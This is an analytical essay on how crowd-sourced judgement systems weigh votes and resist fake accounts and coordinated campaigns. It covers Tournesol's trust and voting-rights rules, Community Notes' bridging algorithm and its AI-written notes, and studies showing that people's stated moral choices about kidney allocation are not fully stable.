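The rule also changes how many fake accounts it takes to move a score. Suppose twenty genuine contributors give a video +0.5, which is enough for a global score of 0.5. Five hostile accounts with full votes can bring it down to zero, because each cancels four supporters. Under the regularised median, the same five accounts would have no effect. But promoting a video has become harder, since lifting an unknown one to 0.5 takes twenty accounts with full votes instead of five.

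That seems a reasonable trade-off for a service that recommends videos. If someone buries a good video, the service can usually find a replacement, but recommending a dangerous one to a large audience may do harm that is hard to undo. The trade-off is less reasonable for the makers of the buried video, or for a subject on which only one good video exists. Because an attacker can create accounts far more easily than Tournesol can recruit volunteers, limiting the influence of each vote offers little protection unless access to voting is also restricted.

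## Who gets a vote and how much it counts, 2021 to 2024

In a Sybil attack, one actor gains influence by running many fake accounts. These accounts are cheap to create, and Hoang and colleagues noted in 2021 that Facebook had removed 6 billion of them in a single year. A determined attacker could easily outnumber Tournesol's thousands of users. No method of combining votes would then protect the results, because most of the data would come from malicious sources.

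The ideal defence would be "proof of personhood", evidence that each account belongs to a human being who has no other account. Hoang and colleagues wrote that no reliable method worked at scale. Five years later, the slides *DAWO voting (2026)* still list, among the key challenges for online voting, letting anyone anywhere take part and enforcing equal votes securely and privately.

Tournesol fell back on email addresses. Its team kept a list of trusted domains (the part of an address after the @ sign) where it seemed unlikely that anyone could create many fake accounts. The list included EPFL, the World Health Organization and Reporters Without Borders. It left out Gmail, where anyone can open an account, and personal websites, whose owners can create as many addresses as they like. An attacker might also break into an honest owner's site and create addresses there.

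In 2021, only verified contributors could affect the global scores. Someone with a Gmail address could compare as many videos as they liked without changing them. Hoang and colleagues admitted that this rule shut out most potential contributors and still didn't guarantee that every account was genuine.

### Vouching for other people

To let more people in, Tournesol allowed users to vouch for one another. Someone who vouches for an account states that a human uses it and that this person has no other account on the platform. Vouching for someone doesn't require agreeing with their opinions or thinking them a good judge of videos.

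The 2021 plan gave each email-verified account some vouching power and certified an account once it had received enough. Hoang and colleagues were still looking for a version that dishonest users couldn't exploit. Their search led to LipschiTrust, an algorithm that gives every account a trust score between 0 and 1 instead of accepting or rejecting it.

An account from a trusted domain starts with a trust of 0.8, and any other account starts with 0. The software then updates everyone's trust with the rule

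new trust = starting trust + 0.8 × sum over vouchers of (voucher's trust ÷ (5 + number of people she vouches for))

and cuts any result above 1 down to 1. It repeats the calculation until the numbers settle, because a change in one person's trust affects everyone she has vouched for.

The 5 in the formula is a "sink". The software acts as if each user had also vouched for five imaginary people, whose share of the trust disappears. The 0.8 in front of the sum is a decay, which makes trust weaker at every step away from the verified accounts. A user with a trust of 1 therefore passes on these amounts:

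| Number of people she vouches for | Trust passed to each | Total passed on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.133 | 0.133 |
| 5 | 0.080 | 0.400 |
| 20 | 0.032 | 0.640 |
| 1,000 | 0.0008 | 0.796 |

Vouching for a thousand fake accounts directly passes on less than 0.8 in total, less than the trust of one account with a verified address. The sink also makes people less reluctant to vouch. Without it, a user's only vouch would pass on 0.8 and a second would halve that to 0.4, so her first friend would have reason to want her not to vouch again. With the sink, the second vouch lowers the first friend's share only from 0.133 to 0.114.

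These amounts are small for honest people too. If a fully trusted user vouches for five people, each gets 0.08, and someone with a Gmail address would need thirteen such vouches to reach full trust. If that person has only one such vouch and vouches for a single friend, the friend gets about 0.01. Vouching can add trusted users, but mostly people who already know several of them.

### How much damage one bad voucher can do

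The fake accounts can also vouch for one another. *Solidago* proves that removing one user's vouches changes the total trust on the platform by at most four times that user's own trust. A user with a trust of 1 can pass on at most 0.8. The recipients can pass on at most 0.8 of that, or 0.64, and the next group at most 0.512. Continued forever, these amounts add up to 4, and the cap at 1 can only make the effect smaller.

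An attacker can get very close to this limit. Suppose a fully trusted user, who is malicious or has had her password stolen, vouches for a thousand fake accounts that all vouch for each other. The trust circulates among them, losing about a fifth each round, and their total comes to about 3.9. Without the decay and the sink, it could circulate without loss until all thousand accounts reached the cap. The theorem therefore gives real protection, but a compromised account can still do considerably more harm than one would expect from the figure of 0.8.

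The theorem also can't limit the number of compromised accounts. A university may have tens of thousands of email addresses, and a campaign that recruits fifty of its students gains fifty accounts with starting trust. Tournesol has no reason to treat these accounts as fake, because each belongs to a real person. LipschiTrust protects against one person pretending to be many, but protection against organised groups has to come from the rule that combines the votes.

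### From trust to voting rights

If voting rights simply equalled trust, the farmer with the Gmail address would still have no vote until someone vouched for him. Tournesol therefore gives people with little trust some extra voting rights, but limits the total for each video:

extra voting rights = 2 + 0.1 × total trust of the people who judged the video

The software uses the extra voting rights to raise everyone below a certain level up to that level. It sets the level so that this uses all the extra rights, with a maximum of one full vote per person.

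Suppose ten fully trusted people and a hundred untrusted people publicly judge the lecture on climate change. The extra voting rights come to 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 3, so each untrusted person gets 0.03 of a vote. Together they have three votes, and the trusted people have ten. Each untrusted person would have 0.3 of a vote if there were only ten of them, and a full vote if there were three.

The fixed 2 in the formula matters most for obscure videos. When no trusted contributor has judged a video, the first two untrusted contributors get a full vote each, so a newcomer's judgments can have a visible effect. Two fake accounts would also get full votes. Under Tournesol's rule for combining scores, however, two full votes can raise an unknown video's global score only to 0.05 or lower it to −0.2, and opening two thousand accounts would have no greater effect.

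A well-known video is safer. In the earlier example, five hostile accounts with full votes cancelled out twenty contributors who had given a video +0.5. But if those twenty are fully trusted, untrusted accounts get at most four votes in total, so the score can't fall below 0.1 however many accounts the attacker opens.

The result changes if the compromised user from the previous example vouches for the attacker's thousand accounts. The accounts then have 3.9 votes from their trust and about 4.4 from the extra voting rights. These roughly 8.3 votes can push the score of a video that twenty trusted people liked down to about −0.33. Tournesol could undo this by removing the compromised user's vouches, provided someone noticed.

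Untrusted newcomers have much less protection than trusted users. In the lecture example, there are ten trusted judges and ten honest untrusted ones, who have 0.3 of a vote each. If an attacker adds 990 fake accounts, the same three votes are split among 1,000 untrusted accounts. The honest newcomers' combined share falls from three votes to 0.03, and the fake accounts take the remaining 2.97. The limit prevents the attacker from overwhelming the trusted judges, but he can take nearly all the influence set aside for people without a trusted address.

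### Why private judgements count half

A judgement that a contributor keeps private gets half the voting right of a public one. Outsiders can check public judgements for suspicious patterns, such as two hundred accounts that all prefer the same channel, but they can't check private ones, which still count. The penalty also gives people a reason to publish their judgements, and Hoang and colleagues wanted public data for research on human judgement.

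The penalty for voting privately falls hardest on the people for whom Tournesol created the private option. A civil servant who thinks a video exposing her ministry deserves a wide audience may lose her job if she says so publicly, yet she is probably better placed than most people to judge whether the video is accurate. If she votes privately to protect herself, her vote counts half as much as a public one. Removing the penalty would help her, but it would also let an attacker hide his accounts' behaviour without losing any influence. Half a vote is a compromise, and there is no mathematical reason to choose a half over a third or two thirds.

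### Simulated attacks

*Solidago* tests the whole scoring process on simulated users, some trustworthy and some not, who judge items with known true scores. The researchers compared the resulting global scores with the true ones. They repeated the tests with 100 random seeds (different sets of random numbers), which makes it unlikely that a result is due to one lucky draw.

The scores were more accurate when a larger share of the users were trustworthy, and less accurate when users were selective about what they judged. The second result is probably more worrying for Tournesol, because its contributors seem to compare mostly videos they admire.

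A video's global score can be misleading even without cheating, because people choose which videos to judge. Suppose 30 of 100 fully trusted people would give a video +2 and the other 70 would give it −1. If all 100 judge it, its global score is −1. If only the 30 who like it do, the score is 0.75. Email checks and vouching can't correct this error because the 30 are real people judging honestly, and the software has no record of what the other 70 think.

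The simulations also showed a trade-off between resilience and accuracy, because the setting that limits an attacker's influence limits everyone else's too. At Tournesol's setting of 0.1, five fully trusted people who all give a video +2 produce a global score of only 0.125. At a setting of 1, the same five would produce 1.25, much closer to their actual rating, but a single hostile vote could move the score by up to one point. The best setting depends on how many attackers there are, which Tournesol can't observe directly.

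The researchers used synthetic data in these tests and assumed that every user who starts with trust is honest. The simulations therefore measure how the software performs once the email filter has worked, but not how often the filter fails. Tournesol would learn more about the attacks that probably threaten it most from a test with a hacked university domain, or with a group of real academics promoting one another's channels.

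### Should some people's votes count more?

The email rule was meant to separate real people from fake ones, but it also favours some real people over others. Universities and international organisations give their staff and students trusted addresses, while most shopkeepers and pensioners have none. In the example with ten trusted and a hundred untrusted judges, each trusted judge has 33 times the influence of each untrusted one, even if all 110 are genuine. Nobody at Tournesol argued for this difference, which is a by-product of security. Vouching reduces it slowly because people tend to vouch for colleagues and friends.

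Hoang and colleagues suggested two ways of departing from equal votes. One was to give stronger voting rights to people from communities with too few contributors. Equal votes among the young, technology-minded men they expected to attract would not give the wider public an equal say. If a community made up half of YouTube's audience but only a tenth of Tournesol's contributors, equal voting would give it a tenth of the votes.

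Pollsters deal with the same problem by weighting their samples. Suppose 90 of 100 contributors are men and 10 are women, while the public is evenly split. To give women half the influence, each woman must count nine times as much as each man. The average would then reflect the balance of the population, but it would be less precise because half of it depends on ten people. These 100 people would provide about as much information as 36 people with equal weights, by the usual formula for weighted samples.

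Weighting also conflicts with the limits on individual influence. If a woman's vote counted as nine full votes, she could move a global score by 0.9 instead of 0.1, and so could an attacker who falsely claimed to be a woman. Tournesol could avoid this by giving each woman one vote and each man a ninth of a vote. But the 100 people would then have only 20 votes between them, a serious loss for a platform already short of judgements. Even if they all admired a video, its score could not rise above 0.5.

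Weighting also requires choosing which groups to balance. Weighting by sex does not correct the balance for older people or Portuguese speakers, and weighting by every characteristic at once leaves many combinations with one member or none. The ten women may be unusual in other ways, since they too chose to join a Swiss project about algorithms. People from groups that face hostility may also have the best reasons not to tell a website which groups they belong to. Modest weights for a few broad characteristics, such as language and age, seem easier to defend than trying to reproduce the full makeup of society.

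The other proposal was to give experts more voting rights on technical subjects such as vaccines and climate change, particularly when judging whether a video is reliable. Hoang and colleagues linked this to a problem that the French philosopher Condorcet studied in the eighteenth century. If 101 voters judge independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, because a misconception is widespread, the majority is right about 2% of the time, and adding more such voters makes it even less likely to be right.

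Equal votes can waste expert knowledge even when ordinary voters do better than chance. Suppose an immunologist is right about vaccine videos 90% of the time, four laypeople are each right 60% of the time, and all five judge independently. A majority vote of the five is right 79% of the time, so the group would do better to follow the immunologist. It would take six such laypeople, all disagreeing with her, to justify overruling her.

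This reasoning for giving experts extra weight applies only to questions with correct answers. Whether a video misstates the results of a vaccine trial has a correct answer, but Tournesol's default criterion is whether a video should be recommended widely, which may not have one. An immunologist can judge whether an animation simplifies the science too much, while a youth worker can judge whether teenagers will watch it. Expertise may even be a handicap in rating how "layman-friendly" a video is, because specialists easily forget what other people find difficult. Extra weight for experts therefore makes most sense on the optional reliability criterion.

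Giving experts more weight also requires someone to decide who the experts are. Tournesol asks contributors to report their own degrees, so giving extra votes for a medical degree would encourage people to invent one. Checking diplomas would reduce the cheating, but Tournesol would still have to decide whether an economist is an expert on climate policy, or a nurse on vaccines. Opponents of expert weighting can fairly say that such decisions would bring back the unaccountable gatekeepers that a public vote was supposed to replace. Its defenders can reply that counting all votes equally on a factual question also does harm, because some viewers act on bad medical advice.

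Both proposals were still under investigation in 2021, and neither appears in the voting rights that *Solidago* describes. Those rights depend on the account's trust, whether the judgement is public, and who else has judged the video. A professor of immunology and a first-year law student with email addresses at the same university start with the same trust. This is understandable, because Tournesol can't yet make the checks needed to give extra weight to experts or underrepresented groups. However, it means the scores don't correct for the overrepresentation that the team predicted.

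### Choosing people by lot

Tournesol could also choose its judges at random instead of relying on volunteers. In 2019, the French government convened 150 randomly chosen people to propose climate policies, and the organisers balanced the group by characteristics such as age, sex, education and region. Fake accounts pose little threat to such a panel because the organisers contact its members and meet them in person. An interest group can't pack it by urging its supporters to sign up. Panel members can also hear from experts and question them before deciding, which brings in specialist knowledge without giving specialists extra votes.

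Random selection doesn't remove self-selection entirely, because people can decline the invitation, and those who accept probably have more free time or more interest in politics. It also shifts power to the organisers, who choose the experts and frame the questions. Tournesol's greatest difficulty would be scale. If 100 panel members each watched 50 videos, and every video needed ten judges, they would cover 500 videos. Tournesol's volunteers had compared 35,000 by 2024, though they covered most far less thoroughly.

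A panel would be better suited to judging a small sample of videos. Tournesol could then compare the panel's scores with its volunteers' scores to see how far the two groups differ. The panel could also settle questions that don't require watching thousands of videos, such as whether private judgements should count half as much as public ones, or whether an immunologist's judgements should count for more on vaccines. Tournesol's developers have answered these questions themselves so far. They would still have to decide whether to draw the panel from Switzerland, from French speakers or from everyone who uses YouTube.

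## Community Notes and agreement across opposed groups, 2021 to 2026

Volunteers on X also judge content for everyone else, and they far outnumber those on Tournesol. In Community Notes, a contributor who thinks a post is misleading writes a short note with a correction or missing context. Other contributors rate the note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and if it passes, X shows it to everyone under the post. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) analysed 213 million of these ratings, which about 1.1 million people had given to 2.3 million notes. That is more than a thousand times as many ratings as Tournesol had comparisons in 2024.

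Community Notes began in January 2021 as an American pilot called Birdwatch. At first a note needed 84% of its ratings to be "helpful", so one political side could meet the threshold alone if it had enough raters. In March 2022 Twitter replaced this rule with a bridging algorithm, which gives more weight to agreement between people with different points of view (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, 2026).

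### Separating quality from viewpoint

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, published the new method while working at Twitter. The software counts "helpful" as 1 and "not helpful" as 0, with "somewhat helpful" now halfway between, and predicts each rating as

predicted rating = overall mean + rater tendency + note quality + (rater viewpoint × note viewpoint)

The rater tendency is high for people who rate most notes helpful. Viewpoints are positive or negative numbers. The model multiplies the rater's viewpoint by the note's, which raises the predicted rating if they are on the same side and lowers it if they are on opposite sides. Note quality is the note's remaining appeal after accounting for the other terms.

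The software adjusts all the numbers together until the predictions come as close as possible to the real ratings. People who rate the same notes alike therefore end up with similar viewpoint numbers, without anyone labelling them left-wing or right-wing.

Suppose a post claims that crime in a city has doubled. One note links to police figures showing a fall and adds a jibe at the politician who wrote the post. A second note gives the figures and stops there. A hundred people rate both notes, 90 with a viewpoint of +1 and ten with a viewpoint of −1. The overall mean is 0.2, and nobody is unusually generous or strict. (All these numbers are invented.)

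| | Note with the jibe | Plain note |
|---|---|---|
| "Helpful" ratings from the 90 | 90 | 72 |
| "Helpful" ratings from the ten | 1 | 8 |
| Share of all ratings | 91% | 80% |
| Note viewpoint | 0.45 | 0 |
| Note quality | 0.35 | 0.60 |

The first note averages 1.0 in the larger camp and 0.1 in the smaller one. A quality of 0.35 and a viewpoint of 0.45 give these averages, since 0.2 + 0.35 + 0.45 = 1.0 and 0.2 + 0.35 − 0.45 = 0.1. The plain note averages 0.8 in both camps, so its viewpoint is zero and its quality is 0.60.

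Wojcik and colleagues set the threshold for showing a note at a quality of 0.40. The old 84% rule would have shown the note with the jibe and withheld the plain one, whereas the new rule does the opposite. In this example, quality depends on the average of the two camps' averages, so the ten people in the smaller camp together count as much as the other 90.

If only the larger camp had rated the note with the jibe, the ratings alone would not be enough to tell whether it was good or merely partisan. The software settles this by penalising large values. The penalty is 0.15 times the square of a note's quality but only 0.03 times the square of its viewpoint, so the software attributes most of the praise to viewpoint. Quality and viewpoint must add up to 0.8 to raise the prediction from 0.2 to 1.0, and the total penalty is smallest when quality is about 0.13 and viewpoint about 0.67. The note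 therefore stays far below the threshold even if thousands more people from the same camp praise it.

The 2022 method then ran the calculation a second time without the least reliable raters. It kept only people whose early ratings matched the verdicts from the first run at least 66% of the time. This test and a similar one for people who had written notes removed about half of the raters. The filter excludes both trolls and people who are often right when most others are wrong.

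X has since added versions of the model for particular topics and groups, along with extra checks. According to Andreou and Sirivianos, one of these checks requires a note's viewpoint to lie between −0.5 and 0.5.

### Which notes appear

Most notes never reach the public. Andreou and Sirivianos found that X had shown 10.85% of the notes with at least five ratings. The share of all proposed notes shown must be lower, because notes with fewer than five ratings can hardly ever pass.

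The share of notes that X showed varied by subject, from 27% for scams to about 7% for elections or immigration and 6% for Israel and Gaza. People on both sides recognise a fake cryptocurrency giveaway, but they often disagree about whether a post on immigration is misleading. Under this rule, X therefore shows the smallest share of notes on the subjects that divide people most, though these subjects may also attract more bad notes.

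The model also allows for only one line of disagreement, although two people who vote for the same party can differ in how much they trust health agencies or mainstream newspapers. To test whether this matters, Andreou and Sirivianos hid some ratings and tried to predict them. The typical error was 0.309 with one viewpoint number per person, 0.290 with two and 0.289 with three. They interpret the first number as left versus right and, more tentatively, the second as trust in institutions.

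Some notes unite left and right but divide people along the second line. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely split people politically, X had shown 71.5% of those that also caused little disagreement along the second line, but 11.7% of those that caused the most. Using a model with two lines wouldn't by itself get the second group shown, because that model also gives these notes low quality scores. X would have to decide whether a note needs agreement across both lines, which would be stricter than the present rule, or across either one, which would be looser.

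In small language communities, a note may go unshown because too few people rate it. X showed 7.8% of notes in Greek, which typically had 19 ratings each, compared with 37 worldwide. After adjusting for the number of ratings, Andreou and Sirivianos put the share of Greek notes shown at 11.7%, slightly above the world average.

### Effects on the spread of posts

The first evidence came from Twitter's own staff. Wojcik and colleagues surveyed Twitter users, showing them misleading posts with or without notes. In the December 2021 survey, notes chosen by the new method made people 41% less likely to agree with a post's claim, compared with 22% for notes chosen by the 84% rule. But the team had used that survey to pick the method from several candidates, which tends to exaggerate the chosen method's effect. In a new survey in April 2022, the reduction was about 26%. In a separate experiment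 during ordinary use of Twitter, people who saw notes were 25 to 34% less likely to like or retweet the posts than people who didn't.

A larger reduction per reader may have little effect on a post's total audience. *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (2023) found no clear reduction in engagement with misleading posts after the company introduced notes widely. The notes probably appeared too late, because a post spreads mostly early on.

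Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024), in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, tracked reposts of 237,677 posts over time. They used a difference-in-differences design, which compared the change in reposts after a note appeared with the change in a comparison group over the same period. Reposts of most posts decline anyway, and a simple before-and-after comparison would attribute that decline to the note. Notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average. They also raised the odds that the author would delete the post by 103%, which would turn a 5% chance of deletion into a chance of nearly 10%. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, cite another study that found a 46% drop in reposts after a note appeared.

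These results are compatible with the early negative one. Suppose a misleading post would get 1,000 reposts in its lifetime, 800 of them before the note appears. If the note then prevents 62% of the remaining 200, the total falls by about 12%, to 876. Chuai and colleagues warned that notes might come too late for the most viral stage. The version of their study published in 2026, which Engadget quotes in *Elon Musk says X will DM you* (2026), still found that notes "often appear too late".

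Part of the delay is deliberate. According to X's documentation from March 2025, the software waits at least 30 minutes before showing a qualifying note. It can wait up to three hours if a separate model predicts that the note will soon lose its status. Faster decisions would rest on fewer ratings, so more notes would appear and then disappear.

### Campaigns against a note

A rule that requires agreement from both sides lets either side block a note. In the crime example, eight of the ten people in the smaller camp found the plain note helpful. If five of them switch to "not helpful", that camp's average falls from 0.8 to 0.3 and the note's quality falls from 0.60 to 0.35. X would then remove the note, although 75 of the 100 raters still find it helpful.

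Columbia Journalism Review describes a possible real-world case of coordinated voting against a note. A conspiracy account called Shadow of Ezra posted an unsupported claim that Jacqueline Kennedy had sought methamphetamine. A note refuting it reached "helpful" status after about three hours. The account then asked its more than 160,000 subscribers on Telegram, a messaging app, to rate the note unhelpful, and about a day later the note lost its status. Nobody can tell from the timing alone whether the campaign caused this. Researchers at Columbia's Tow Center found at least twenty other instances in which this channel or another had urged subscribers to vote notes down.

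Andreou and Sirivianos, reviewing earlier work, report simulations suggesting that small organised groups can also change which notes appear. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) argue in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* that the basic model is weak partly because it gives all raters equal influence once it has allowed for their viewpoints. They propose estimating the quality of each person's ratings as well, so that careless or hostile ones count for less. This faces some of the same difficulty as expert votes on Tournesol, because someone has to define a good rating. X's defences include a check for sudden bursts of ratings, but it can only delay a note, not keep one on display.

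### Notes written by AI

Community Notes shows a tenth of its proposed notes, so it needs many proposals. In September 2025, X began letting outside developers connect AI programs that write notes, while people continued to rate them. By September 2026, X was showing 86% more notes a day than just before the change.

Most of the AI notes come from X's own program. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes, report that in June 2026 the program wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that X showed, while using 22% of the raters' votes. Indicator, which runs an *AI Community Notes tracker*, reported that eight AI bots were writing half of the notes. On 42% of the posts with a public note, no person had proposed one. Volunteers may have missed these posts, or seeing an AI note may have discouraged them from writing their own.

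The developers have built the program around raters' approval. One model estimates which posts are likely to receive a successful note, and two others draft notes, one of them trained on what people previously found helpful. Another rejects drafts that raters probably won't like. After publication, a further model checks incoming votes every minute and can withdraw a note after only three votes. This should produce accurate notes if raters reward accuracy, but if they also reward a confident tone or a familiar source, the program will learn to produce those too. Miller and colleagues' evaluation measures approval, speed and the number of votes used, but not how often the notes are wrong.

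AI can also do little to shorten the time people take to rate notes, and it doesn't always start early. Half of the posts in the program's largest feed were more than three hours old when they arrived, because a post enters the feed only after users have questioned it.

### Agreement and truth

The obvious objection to bridging is that it selects for agreement rather than truth. People who usually disagree can share a mistake, and one side may reject a true statement. Renée DiResta, who has studied election rumours for several cycles, built an AI note writer for claims about American elections. She reports in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (Agents of Influence) that writing an accurate, neutrally worded correction does not guarantee that raters will publish it. *Community Notes* (2025), a study of participation across languages, adds that bridging does not address bias by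 omission. Readers may assume a false post is fine if nobody writes a note on it or one side refuses to approve any.

Defenders of Community Notes can point to a study, cited by Miller and colleagues, in which 97% of the notes X showed on COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate. That figure doesn't cover the accurate notes that X withheld. In Andreou and Sirivianos's data, X showed only 9% of notes on that subject, and an unknown share of the rest were true.

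A better reply is that a correction has to persuade people who are inclined to believe the post. Wojcik and colleagues cite a survey in which about 70% of Republicans expected fact-checkers to favour one side. Research reviewed in *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) found that people, whatever their politics, trusted notes more than bare warnings such as "checked by fact-checkers". On this view, bridging selects the correction that both sides will listen to, and its designers don't have to claim that agreement makes a statement true.

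This is a convincing reason to add notes to a platform, but a less convincing reason to drop other checks. In 2025, Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and introduced notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. TikTok and YouTube have adopted similar schemes. Yet volunteers often rely on professional fact-checkers for their evidence. Miller and colleagues note that when volunteers write about a claim that fact-checkers have already documented, they are twice as likely to cite a fact-checking source as another kind. Meta has also recognised that notes may not suit every country. In its *Community Notes PAO Request* (2025), it asked its Oversight Board, which reviews its content policies, what should lead it to leave a country out of the international roll-out.

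### From notes to whole feeds

An ordinary recommender system can use the same formula as Community Notes. It ranks posts by the whole prediction for each person, including the product of the person's viewpoint and the post's, so people see posts that suit their side. A bridging feed would rank posts by the quality term alone.

Wojcik and colleagues mention two early uses of bridging outside fact-checking. One was a leaderboard of Twitter users whose posts both Democrats and Republicans had liked. The other is Polis, an online public consultation tool that groups participants by how they vote on one another's statements and highlights the statements that all the groups support. Ovadya and Thorburn set out the general case for bridging in 2023, and others have since proposed it for recommender systems.

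However, a feed has more purposes than a note. If someone follows Portuguese knitting channels, it doesn't matter to them whether non-knitters like those channels, but a feed ranked only by broad agreement would rank them low. Weyl and colleagues try to address this in their 2025 proposal for "prosocial media". They would label each post with the communities whose internal divisions it bridges, so that a post could succeed by uniting knitters without having to appeal to the whole country.

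Tournesol's low quantile also favours agreement, but it takes no account of which camp the objections come from. Suppose a hundred people judge two videos, and each gives either +1 or −1. The first video has 15 opponents, who make up the whole of the smaller camp. The second has 30 opponents, spread evenly across both camps. For the bridging model, +1 counts as "helpful", −1 as "not helpful", and the overall mean is again 0.2:

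| | 15 opponents, all from one camp | 30 opponents, spread across both |
|---|---|---|
| Bridging: quality (threshold 0.40) | 0.30, fails | 0.50, passes |
| Tournesol: global score | 0.63 | −1 |

The two rules give opposite results. Bridging protects a small group whose members object together, such as the immigrants in the degrading comedy sketch example, even if they make up less than a fifth of the voters. It also gives less weight to scattered dislike, which may only reflect differences in taste. Tournesol's rule is easier to explain and doesn't depend on a statistical guess about which divide matters.

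Bridging also needs enough people from both camps, and enough items judged by both, to tell the camps apart. Tournesol's sparse data would make this difficult. The software would also bridge whichever divide best explained its contributors' answers, which may not be the divide that matters to the public.

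## Whether people's stated moral judgements are stable, 2023 to 2026

Tournesol's scores and the bridging model in Community Notes treat an answer as evidence of a view the person already holds. If a contributor would answer differently next week even though nothing relevant had changed, it is less clear what her score measures. Most projects that learn people's moral views can't detect such changes because they ask each question only once.

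Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, showed people profiles of two invented patients and asked which one should receive the only available kidney. Participants made 60 such choices in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Most pairs of patients were random, but six pairs, three easy and three meant to be hard, appeared in every session. The researchers swapped the patients' positions and reordered their details to make the repeats harder to notice.

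In one hard case from the second and larger study, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, had one elderly dependent and had waited five years for a kidney. The second would gain 20 years, had no dependents and had waited three years. They also differed in weight and in how many hours they could work afterwards. The results for the three hard cases come from the 52 participants who answered at least half of the questions:

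| | Answers favouring the first patient | Answers matching the person's own usual choice | Average time for usual choices | Average time for other choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard case 1 | 63% | 86% | 10.0 seconds | 11.4 seconds |
| Hard case 2 | 53% | 86% | 9.1 seconds | 13.7 seconds |
| Hard case 3 | 72% | 88% | 9.1 seconds | 12.4 seconds |

In the easy cases, people gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time. Only five of the 52 people gave the same answer every time to all six repeated questions, and in a hard case some chose each of the two patients equally often. A study with 19 participants found fewer changes, but only one of its supposedly hard cases divided people much. In that case, they gave their usual answer 90% of the time.

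People are less consistent than a figure of 86% suggests. Someone who chose by coin toss 20 times would match her own more frequent answer about 59% of the time, so 59% is effectively the bottom of the scale. Someone who gives her usual answer 86% of the time will contradict herself in about 24% of randomly chosen pairs of answers. Misclicks don't seem to explain much of this, because the second study asked people to confirm each choice and they went back to change it in fewer than 2% of cases.

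Boerstler and colleagues point to similar figures from an earlier study by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, in which 8 to 20% of participants reversed their judgement on trolley-style dilemmas about whether to sacrifice a few people to save more. The participants in the kidney study were few, mostly American, and had nothing at stake, so the exact rate may not carry over to doctors, patients or people judging videos.

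### Difficulty and response time

The data don't suggest that people changed their answers because they were rushing. In the second study, answers to repeated questions were 93% stable overall and 92% stable among answers that took at least nine seconds. In the hard cases, unusual answers took longer than the others.

Having more details to compare didn't explain why people changed their answers either. In one easy case the options differed in all five details, as they did in the hard cases, but people answered it consistently.

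Difficulty was the best predictor of whether people changed their answers. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each person's choices, which gave every patient a score based on that person's priorities. The closer the two patients' scores, the more often the person changed her answer (the rank correlation between the score gap and stability was 0.54 in the hard cases). Part of this link may come from the method, because the repeated questions were also used to fit the model, which tends to give two patients similar scores if someone keeps changing her mind about them. But the pattern is plausible and fits the longer response times.

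The researchers then looked for changes in how people decided. They fitted a separate model to each person's answers from each session and applied each model to all 5.76 million possible pairs of patients. Two models of the same person agreed on 80% of the pairs on average, and models of two different people agreed on 73%.

The comparison is uneven, so it is weak evidence that people resemble themselves only slightly more than they resemble strangers. Each same-person model was trained on one session of at most 60 answers, while each model used to compare different people was trained on all of a person's sessions, up to 600 answers. When the researchers simulated people who followed one fixed rule perfectly, models from different sessions still agreed on only 89% of the pairs, so more than half of the apparent inconsistency would arise even if nobody ever wavered. Boerstler and colleagues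 take the remaining gap as evidence that people change how they decide between sessions, but random wavering on close calls could also produce some of it.

### Choosing the most informative question

Close calls are also the questions a designer would most like to ask. If a contributor has already put the lecture on climate change far above the misleading clip, asking her to compare them again adds little. Her answer on a pair that the model can't predict reveals more about her priorities. Active learning algorithms choose each question by how much the answer is likely to reveal. Tournesol's founders hoped to use active learning to suggest pairs of videos, because contributors' time is scarce.

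Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, tested the idea on simulated people. Each one had a weight for every feature of the options, such as a patient's age, and chose the option with the higher weighted total. One active method selected the pair closest to a tie under its current model. Another, a Bayesian method, tracked many plausible models and selected the question that would best narrow them down. The researchers compared both with selecting questions at random, using at most 50 questions.

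Both active methods learned faster than random questioning as long as the simulated person's priorities stayed the same. When the priorities changed partway through, some simulated people dropped all but one feature, as a tired participant might, while others took in more features or switched to entirely new weights. With five features, the Bayesian method usually recovered and overtook random questioning within about 20 more questions. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both active methods often did no better than random questioning, and sometimes worse, because they had chosen their earlier questions to refine priorities the person no longer had.

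The advantage of active learning also depended on the type of inconsistency. In one test, people kept the same weights but wavered when choosing, mostly between options they valued almost equally, and the Bayesian method still beat random questioning. In another, the weights themselves varied from question to question, and the advantage almost disappeared.

Tournesol's model allows for answers that waver but not for views that change, because it assumes that a contributor's scores are fixed. An answer from three years ago has the same weight as one from yesterday. If a contributor has since come to care more about accuracy, her scores will mix her old and new standards, and more comparisons will correct this only slowly. Keswani and colleagues suggest giving recent answers more weight, which helps if people's views develop but discounts good data if they waver. Their simulations can't show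 which is more common in real people.

### How people explain their choices

Some of the same researchers later interviewed 20 members of the American public about who should get a kidney (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025, *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*). Each participant chose one patient from each of three pairs, including two of the hard cases from the stability study, and gave reasons aloud.

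Half of them used a threshold or otherwise treated a feature in a way that a simple weight can't capture. One participant cared whether a patient had dependents but not how many, reasoning that losing a parent is terrible whether it happens to one child or two. Suppose having any dependents is worth 2 points and having more adds nothing. A model with one weight per dependent would assign about 1 point to each, giving too little credit for the first and too much for the second.

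Other participants changed the weight of one feature depending on another. Two thought that a patient's children mattered only if the children were young, or if the patient was young enough that they probably were. One gave more weight to time on the waiting list when the patients were otherwise similar. An additive model, which gives each feature a fixed weight and adds up the results, can't represent either pattern.

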